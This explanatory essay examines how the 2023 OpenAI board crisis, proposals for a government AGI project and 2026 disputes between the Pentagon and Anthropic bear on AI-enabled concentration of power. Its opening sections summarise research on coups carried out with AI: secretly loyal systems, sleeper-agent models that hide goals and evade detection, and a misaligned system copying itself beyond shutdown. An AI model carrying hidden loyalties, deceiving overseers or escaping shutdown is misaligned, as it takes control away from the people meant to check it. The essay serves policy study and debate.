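# How lab governance crises and political events from 2023 to 2026 raised concern about AI and the concentration of power

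## The events and the ideas needed to follow the argument

The concern about AI and the concentration of power is that a small group could use AI to gain control over other people that no institution can check. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, had discussed this danger for years, mostly in theory. Between November 2023 and December 2026, events in the United States gave them real cases to debate. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive and reinstated him within days. A commission that advises Congress called for a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. DOGE, a new government body initially associated with Elon Musk, gained access to federal data. The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals,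 after the company insisted on limits on how the military could use its AI.

None of these events was a coup, and no one used AI to take over a government. Some researchers see a warning in them, based on an argument about much more capable AI. The starting premise of that argument is that the AI works as its owners intend.

### Misalignment and deliberate use

Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. For example, a company might train a system to run its computer networks, and the system might learn to copy itself to machines that nobody can switch off. But a system that works perfectly could also be dangerous. A president could order it to read every official's messages and list the people likely to object if he cancels an election, and it could produce the list overnight.

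In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Daniel Filan raised the concern that if alignment researchers succeed in getting AI systems to do what a person wants, they could supply a would-be dictator with a dependable army. Davidson, a senior research fellow at the AI strategy research institute Forethought, did not think that solving alignment would raise the risk much. A president who knows that his AI is misaligned would be unwise to give it weapons, but one who wrongly believes that it is aligned would stage his coup anyway and perhaps lose the country to the AI later. The coup would therefore happen whether the AI was aligned or secretly misaligned, and alignment research would mostly affect who ruled afterwards.

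Davidson granted one exception. If everybody knew that alignment remained unsolved, that knowledge would deter plotters, and a publicly known solution would remove the deterrent. The exception may matter a good deal, since generals are unlikely to hand weapons to software they openly distrust.

### Coups, power grabs and backsliding

A power grab is an illegitimate attempt by company insiders or state officials to gain unchecked control. Power concentration is the broader term. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses it only for an extreme case in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future. Power grabs are one way this could happen. Wealth is another, because if AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, the government would lose its financial reason to care whether ordinary citizens prosper. A third is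 interference with people's ability to understand what is going on and act together. Power can therefore concentrate without anyone breaking a law. A successful power grab can also fall short of full concentration, because no single government today makes all the important decisions in the world.

A coup is a power grab aimed at the state. In an interview with AXRP, Davidson distinguished military coups, in which officers take over suddenly, from executive coups, in which a lawful head of state removes one check after another until none is left. He gave Venezuela as the clearest example of an executive coup and noted that it is hard to say on which day such a coup happens. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by relying on AI instead of the human supporters it would once have needed.

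Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks by people who hold office lawfully. It can end in an executive coup, though it often doesn't. Political scientists sometimes use the term more broadly. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) counted coups as a form of it. She found that open coups and blatant election-day fraud had declined since the Cold War, while elected leaders had become more likely to enlarge their own powers. She also judged the newer forms easier to reverse, which is somewhat reassuring, but her evidence came from governments that still needed large human staffs.

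### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, centres its argument on this need for other people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse an order, leak it to the press, go on strike or deliberately work slowly. Their ability to do so spreads power through a society, even one without elections.

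AI that could do their jobs would end this dependence. Whoever controlled the AI would no longer have to persuade the people it replaced, and could decide in advance which orders it would obey. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, because the new ruler could replace the strikers. He could also replace his own allies, which is why the three researchers expect such a regime to be more stable than any past dictatorship, whose leaders always had to keep some inner circle content.

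Staff numbers show the scale of the change. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Each of those people has had at least some say in what the organisation can get away with.

Davidson argued on the AXRP podcast that a plotter could seize power without automating a whole army. He drew on *Seizing Power*, a book on military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. In Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers start to side with them. A tenth of the army can beat the rest this way, provided that the rest cannot find out how many of their comrades oppose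 the coup. Similarly, 10% of an AI force could be enough if those machines secretly obeyed the plotter and the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

The argument assumes AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Forethought's researchers considered systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They also assumed robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimated that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. They acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but cited many researchers and industry leaders who found it plausible within five or ten years. Someone who expects it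 in fifty years could accept the whole argument and still see little reason for alarm now.

### Three risk factors

Forethought's researchers named three ways in which AI of this kind would make coups easier. Their examples are all invented.

Singular loyalty means that the AI systems in an institution obey one leader above law and rules. For example, a country in a tense stand-off with a rival might buy robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. This can happen without anyone planning a coup at the start. A leader has ordinary reasons to want obedient staff and real authority to cite, and in a crisis few people will delay a deployment to argue about edge cases. Davidson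 told AXRP that such loyalty could be enough for an executive coup without either of the other two factors. He thought that a robot army answering only to the president would violate the clear intent of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that its literal text forbids one.

Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. For example, a chief executive who has replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually the army would buy weapons designed by such systems. The evidence for this factor was thin in 2025. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get the chance to act on it, which shows that the basic idea works. But Forethought concedes that such deception was crude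 and easy to discover, and that planting it in a prominent system would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Both obstacles could shrink once AI does the research. Detection should improve too, and nobody knows whether it will improve more than concealment.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. In the example, a government centralises AI development on security grounds, and only the president and a handful of senior officials can use its best hacking tools. When the legislature resists him, the president hacks his own country's automated forces, disables some, and uses the rest to impose martial law. Exclusive access matters here because rivals with equally good AI could find the weaknesses first or fight back. Forethought's researchers expected access to narrow both across and within organisations. Rising training costs,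 AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could leave fewer organisations at the frontier. Inside each organisation, security rules could shut out most employees while the people at the top exempt themselves. Companies already used new models internally for months before releasing them.

The factors also reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI inside a company is the easiest tool for planting secret loyalties, and a large lead in capability makes those loyalties hard for outside auditors to find. Davidson was less sure what exclusive access could achieve alone. He told AXRP that its most obvious use would be getting advice on how to put loyal AI into the army and the government.

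### Company insiders and state officials

A state power grab and an insider power grab start from different positions. A head of state already has lawful authority, a public following and command of the armed forces. He can openly demand loyal AI and call the demand proper, so he has little need for secret loyalties, which are technically harder to build. But he may not directly control the companies that build the AI.

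A company executive has that control but no legal authority to command troops. He would have to secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army buys, or use a huge lead in AI to build his own force before anyone could stop him. In Forethought's scenario for the second path, a government tries to break up a company that has become an industrial monopoly, and the chief executive has his robot workforce manufacture an army of tiny drones.

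Davidson acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that the corporate case is the more speculative of the two. The historical precedents mostly involve rich American companies interfering in very poor countries, and he knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its weapons on its own government. He suggested this was because a manufacturer needs soldiers to use its weapons and is only one of several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a market with one to three leading AI companies would weaken the obstacle posed by other suppliers.

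The distinction is less clear in a centralized project, meaning a single national effort, led or closely controlled by the government, to build AGI. In Forethought's longest scenario, the US government appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to run such a project. He replaces its human researchers with AI that answers only to him, has that AI build hidden loyalties into systems the military later deploys, and then surrounds the White House with combat robots. Reeves is a government appointee, but he acts as an insider, using his control of the project against the president.

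### Chronology

- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within five days.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts a government-led AGI project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends that Congress fund an AGI programme on the model of the Manhattan Project.
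- 20–21 January 2025: President Trump creates DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, and the next day announces $500 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure.
- July 2025: Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).
- 3 March 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude its products from contracts, four days after he announced the step, by the account in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.
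- 5 June 2026: Trump floats partial government ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.
- August and 25 September 2026: A district court rules against the Pentagon's action under one statute and an appeals court upholds it under another, as lawyers explain in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).
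- 4 October 2026: Trump puts Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress from January in the midterm elections, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*.
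- 18 November 2026: The government asks the full appeals court to refuse Anthropic a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.
- Early December 2026: AI companies meet government representatives about carrying out a self-regulation accord that they signed with Trump in late September, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

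People who have followed these events interpret them in five main ways. Some think company leaders are the danger. Some think government should run or own the most advanced AI, while others think a single government project would itself concentrate power. Others see the danger in companies acting together with the executive branch (the president and the departments and agencies the president oversees). Still others think nobody can learn much about advanced AI from these events.

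## The view that company leaders are the danger, and the OpenAI board crisis behind it

On this view, the people best placed to misuse advanced AI are those who run the companies building it. They would have the most capable systems before anyone else, and the boards that supervise them may have only formal control. In emails from 2017, OpenAI's founders worried that one of them might end up in control of AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of AGI, later testified in court that the team was particularly worried about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

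The main evidence for this view is that OpenAI's board tried to fire Sam Altman and failed, even though OpenAI had deliberately given the board more legal power over the company than boards of technology start-ups usually have.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a company that could take outside investment and placed it under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything above that.

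The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later plans to restructure, published the wording of the company's operating agreement, which puts the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit".

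Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on the board. Altman had presented this arrangement as a safeguard against himself, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark after the crisis in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

By then the board had shrunk from eight or more members to six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

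### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chair, though they expected him to stay at the company. The only reason they gave in their public statement that day (OpenAI, 2023) was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

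Brockman quit within hours. Three more people left that night, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Over the weekend OpenAI's remaining executives urged the directors to resign and appoint a "qualified board". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described an open letter in which employees later claimed that the directors refused and told the executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Within two days of the firing, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming platform Twitch.

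Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. In their letter of Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for all of them (Fortune, 2023). About 500 people signed at first. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 staff had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

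Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter. Sutskever had voted for the firing three days earlier, and he wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in it. That left three directors holding out, and investors discussed suing them.

Many of the employees also had money at stake. Before the firing, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees of private companies can rarely sell their shares, so the sale was a chance for many of OpenAI's staff to become rich. Altman's removal put it in doubt.

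The remaining directors were at first willing to find out whether the staff would really leave, but on 21 November they agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only old director to remain. The share sale resumed, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of the events, and Altman said the company had not lost a single employee. Campbell, who stayed for another year, testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

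### Why the directors acted

Toner gave her account six months later in an interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. He also gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes several times, so they could not judge how well the processes worked.

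Toner also said that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper in the autumn of 2023 that seemed to favour OpenAI's rival Anthropic. By then the directors were already discussing whether to fire him. In October two executives told the directors that they, too, could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots to support their complaints. Toner said that both executives had since tried to play down those conversations.

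McCauley's account agrees with hers. In video testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a judge dismissed in 2026, she said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She also described resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on his behaviour. Murati testified too, and her evidence is harder to attribute to resentment at losing, since she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others.

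The directors who took over defended Altman. After Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI's governance in *The Economist* in May 2024, Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found him "highly forthcoming", as reported in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). McCauley testified that, at the time of the firing, she and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

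Taylor and Summers relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which finished in March 2024 after interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released, WilmerHale found that the firing followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had not acted out of worry about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

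This counts against many commentators' early assumption that the directors had fired Altman because he was releasing AI too quickly. Yet Toner's complaint about safety processes contradicts the review less than it first appears to, because a lawyer could reasonably describe it as a loss of trust. She claimed that the directors could not find out whether the company's products were safe because they could not believe what Altman told them. She did not claim that a particular product was dangerous.

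The review also has limits as evidence. A committee of Taylor and Summers commissioned it, and both had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers examined Toner's examples or what they concluded about them. Still, the summary contains findings awkward for Altman. The lawyers concluded that the old board's statement about his lack of candour accurately described its reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

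The directors accused Altman of keeping the board from knowing what he was doing, though none alleged that he planned to seize power over anyone outside OpenAI. Their accusation may be the more useful one to examine for the argument about company leaders, because a board that does not know what its chief executive is doing cannot stop him from doing something worse.

### Legal power and effective power

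The board had the legal right to fire Altman, as WilmerHale agreed, but it could not make the decision last a week. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News distinguished the directors' legal power, which came from OpenAI's governing documents, from Altman's actual power, which came from his following among the staff, his investors' support and his friends in Silicon Valley. They called it a possibly "frightening realization" that a charismatic leader, or even a well-timed share sale, could override carefully planned controls on a technology like AGI.

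Microsoft also had no formal say in who ran OpenAI. But OpenAI needed more and more money to train its models, which gave Microsoft practical leverage, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. When 747 employees threatened to resign, Microsoft's offer to hire them all, under Altman and with the computers they needed, made the threat much more believable. Without that offer, each employee would have had to weigh loyalty to Altman against losing a salary and shares that might soon be worth a fortune.

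The directors could have let the staff leave. They had reportedly said that OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with its mission, and if they had meant it, the staff's threat to leave would not have swayed them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, took their decision to give way as proof that they wanted to preserve the company. They also had little to gain from destroying it, because the researchers would have gone on building AI at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board had authority.

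Even the board's legal power was less certain than it looked. The lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that US law would let directors serve the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of those of investors and employees.

But the directors did win some concessions through their legal power. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and the company had to submit to a review. Toner pointed out that employees had heard the only options were Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the end of the company, and that the actual settlement was neither. These gains were partly temporary, since Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, on the day OpenAI announced the result of the review.

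### The case that the board simply did it badly

Several experts on corporate governance blamed the directors more than the structure. MacLellan (2023) collected their criticisms in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*. The board was small and inexperienced, kept its own chair out of the decision, and surprised the company's largest investors. It also announced the firing on a Friday afternoon, which gave employees no chance to talk it through with anyone. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, thought the directors might have been right to fire Altman but undermined their own goals by doing it so poorly.

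WilmerHale's findings support much of this. The directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They did not foresee that firing him would destabilise the company, and by Monday their first choice of interim chief executive was demanding that they resign.

Toner says the board had no choice but to act in secret. The directors believed that as soon as Altman suspected anything, he would do everything he could to undermine them, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. If she is right, some of the poor execution was due to the company's structure. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information, in a company whose staff and investors are loyal to him, can't investigate him openly or line up support in advance without alerting him.

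The board's secrecy before the firing doesn't explain why it said so little afterward, though. Once Altman was out, the directors could have told employees that he had misled the board about safety processes, and some of the 747 who threatened to quit might have hesitated. Instead, staff facing the possible loss of their company got one vague sentence from the board. Legal caution may be part of the reason, but the directors still had a choice, and a different board could decide to say more.

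Better planning might have secured Murati's support and given employees a reason to wait, though it would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's ability to hire everyone. So the crisis is weak evidence that no board can remove the head of an AI company. It is better evidence that a board that acts in secret and doesn't explain itself is likely to lose to a popular chief executive, particularly when his staff are about to sell their shares.

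### From a chatbot company to AGI

The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies risks to humanity's survival, responded to Altman's old assurance about the board by telling Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." In 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and a popular chatbot. The worry is that if directors with clear legal authority could not remove its chief executive then, they are unlikely to be able to once the company has AGI.

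The task will probably become harder, partly because more money would be at stake. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Sutskever, who had left the company two years earlier, told the court his stake was worth about $7 billion. Employees and investors with fortunes of that size would resist anything that threatened their wealth, and a company with AGI could be worth far more.

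Directors would also find it harder to know what was happening inside the company. Toner called the chief executive the board's main source of information about it. If AI systems that followed his orders wrote the company's internal reports and monitored its staff, he could control nearly everything the directors saw. Such a company might have no executives like the two who came forward with screenshots in October 2023, or those executives might not dare to collect them.

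Time would also matter more. The 2023 crisis lasted five days. At the speeds Forethought's researchers expected of future AI, each copy that still obeyed a chief executive could do between five months and five years of work for him in five days.

However, the directors in 2023 asked employees to accept the loss of a successful boss because of an unexplained lack of candour. This argument is about a different case, in which employees are asked to help stop a man who is taking over the country. If the directors had shown evidence of such a plan, people who fought to keep Altman as chief executive might well have abandoned him, and Microsoft would have had strong reasons not to hire him.

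That objection depends on directors having the evidence, and a chief executive planning a power grab would try hard to leave none. The directors might then be in the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023, with a long series of incidents that each had an innocent explanation and a growing sense that they could not believe the chief executive. Toner said that this was the difficulty with Altman. A board that can act only on proof may be too late to stop a careful plotter, but one that acts on suspicion needs the trust of staff and investors, and OpenAI's directors had too little of it.

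### Staff who can leave

The crisis also supports a more hopeful conclusion, that employees can limit the power of a lab's leaders. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023), published in the days before the settlement, described AI as under the control of a tiny group of technology leaders, companies and investors. But neither Altman nor the directors could settle the matter without several hundred employees. In *OpenAI's Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023), Yaron Nili, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, said he could not recall such a swift and strong move by a workforce.

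The staff used this power to help their chief executive, which is unusual but has happened before. In 2014, employees and customers of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, protested for weeks after the removal of its president, Arthur T. Demoulas, and he got his job back. But workers could also use this power against their boss. Researchers who can ruin a company by leaving could threaten to leave if their chief executive ordered them to build secret loyalties into a military system. Their threat would restrain him much as soldiers and officials can restrain a dictator.

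For this to protect the public, employees have to know what their leader is doing, object to it, and be willing to act together. Toner's account gives reasons to doubt all three. She said that employees believed the company would collapse without Altman, that some were about to make a lot of money, and that others were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Her claim about fear is difficult to test because frightened and loyal employees signed the same letter, but Murati's case shows that a signature did not necessarily mean trust. When Campbell left at the end of 2024 after learning that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team, her departure alone put no comparable pressure on the company.

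AI that can do the staff's work would weaken this check. Suppose AI systems do nine-tenths of the work at a future OpenAI, and 97% of the employees resign in protest at something the chief executive has done. If the AI can carry on without them, the company loses only about a tenth of its output, which it can probably recover by running more copies. The employees would also be less valuable to a rival with its own AI, so an offer like Microsoft's would be less likely.

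Employees' leverage might not decline gradually. If everything else depends on the last tenth of the work, such as checking whether a new model is safe to run, the people who do it could still bring the company to a halt. They would keep that leverage until AI could do their part too, and then they could lose it quickly. In the meantime, the chief executive would have to keep perhaps thirty people happy instead of 770, and he could choose them for their loyalty and pay them enormous sums.

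Automation would also remove the leverage that got Altman reinstated. He could threaten to rebuild OpenAI at Microsoft because its ability to make advanced AI depended on people who were willing to follow him there. If that ability lay mostly in the AI systems themselves, it would belong to the company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors could then fire the chief executive without losing it.

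The outcome would then depend on whose orders the AI followed. If it took orders from the chief executive personally, he could ignore his dismissal whether or not the staff supported him. If it took orders from whoever lawfully held the office, the board would be in a far stronger position than it was in 2023. The arrangements that OpenAI announced in 2019 dealt with votes, financial stakes and profits, but did not specify who could give orders to the company's AI or lock a dismissed chief executive out of it.

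## The view that government should run or own the most advanced AI

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove their chief executive but could not make his removal last. A government could presumably enforce its decisions better, because it has courts, police and an army. People who hold this view think elected officials should control any AI powerful enough to threaten a state, much as they control nuclear weapons. They agree on little else, and their proposals include a secret military project, a public veto over dangerous AI, and a share of the profits for every citizen.

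### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He then published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* and launched an investment fund focused on AGI. The fund gave him a financial stake in the boom he predicted, but readers can judge most of his argument without trusting him.

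The argument for government control starts from the speed of AI progress. Aschenbrenner thought AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, soon afterwards, because AI would take over AI research. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the assumptions behind this timetable needed more scrutiny. The timetable looks less eccentric now than it did in 2024. In December 2026 the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), described models that solve complex problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Aschenbrenner had expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, to change the mood in Washington around this time.

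He also thought AGI would be easy to steal. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He warned that unless companies put up better barriers, they would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because a successful thief would keep the theft secret. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort. He thought defending against it would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, offices built for secret work and guards at the data centres, and that the need for security alone was, in a sense, enough to require a government project. But the state might be able to provide that security without running the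 project, by vetting a company's staff and guarding its buildings while leaving the company to decide what to build.

Rivalry with China made speed and secrecy matter more. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that argues for government control, Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of a few months could be decisive in a war. A merged national effort could pool scientists and chips to win that lead, then use some of it for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when test results looked ambiguous. Competing companies would struggle to agree on such a pause. This argument assumes that China is racing too, or soon will be. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would probably launch a formidable AGI effort in the following few years.

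One premise of Aschenbrenner's argument was that company leaders should not hold such power: "You can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button." He thought it quite plausible that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. In an apparent reference to OpenAI, he added that the special governance structures of AI companies had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He contrasted this with the US military, which could have seized power at any time but which laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have helped to restrain for centuries. However, AI could replace those generals too, which weakens the example.

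Aschenbrenner did not think regulation could work, because in the decisive year the situation would change every week and officials would have to make life-or-death decisions before anyone had agreed on a safety standard. He was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he preferred it to start-ups under commercial pressure to race.

He concluded that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project. He thought the country would need such a project "regardless of the Administration".

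Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive. He predicted that the government would step in, and said it remained open whether it would do so well. Someone could accept that prediction and still dread the outcome. But much of the chapter argues that no other option is sane, which needs separate support. For instance, fear of Chinese spying might well lead Congress to take over the labs even if a takeover were not the best response. In early December 2026, the companies were still separate and were discussing self-regulation with the government. His forecast still had one or two years to come true.

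### Two comparisons with the Manhattan Project

Five months after the essay appeared, an official bipartisan body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended something similar. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the top recommendation of the 32 it published on 19 November 2024 urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The plan included a role for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.

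Critics thought the evidence was too weak to justify something as dangerous as a militarised race. A crash programme makes most sense if the other side already has one, and may otherwise prompt it to start one. The original Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German bomb that Germany turned out to be nowhere near building. The commission also favoured partnerships with private companies but offered no specific investment strategy, so it's unclear how closely its programme would have resembled Aschenbrenner's.

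A year later, in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump ordered an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy (2025), which runs the mission, wants to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, a different stated purpose from that of the commission's programme. The energy secretary must build a platform that combines computing resources such as the national laboratories' supercomputers, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. Tech Policy Press listed six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

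Genesis is therefore a government programme to use AI in research. It could meet its goal without anyone building AGI and without officials taking control of OpenAI or Anthropic. The main reason to count it as the start of Aschenbrenner's project would be the historical comparison in the presidential order.

### From oversight to full control

Nationalization can mean anything from holding some shares to running the laboratory. A government can also have a great deal of power over AI through oversight alone, where companies own and run their systems while officials set rules, inspect the systems and sometimes stop a release. In mid-2026 the Trump administration delayed the global release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a government order led to a temporary suspension of access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership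 Stake in Company*.

Contracts make the government a customer that can bargain over what it buys. Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the cloud companies. He admitted that this would leave far more in private hands than nuclear weapons policy does, because no company may possess a finished warhead. If the government compels access, the company loses the right to refuse. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

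The powers a government gets from part ownership depend on the type of shares it holds. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for non-voting shares, which would pass profits to citizens, and for golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Non-voting shares could make the public rich without further limiting the chief executive, whereas a golden share could block his decisions but might earn nothing. Under full control, officials would also decide what AI to build, who could use it and whose orders it would obey.

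### The ownership proposals of 2026

Around the beginning of March 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over use restrictions, Altman remarked that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He said he had thought so for a long time, but that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* paired the remark with a blunter one from Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir. Karp said that companies would bring nationalization on themselves if they took everyone's office jobs and refused to help the military. The journalist Casey Newton thought Altman wanted to avoid a government takeover, at least for the time being.

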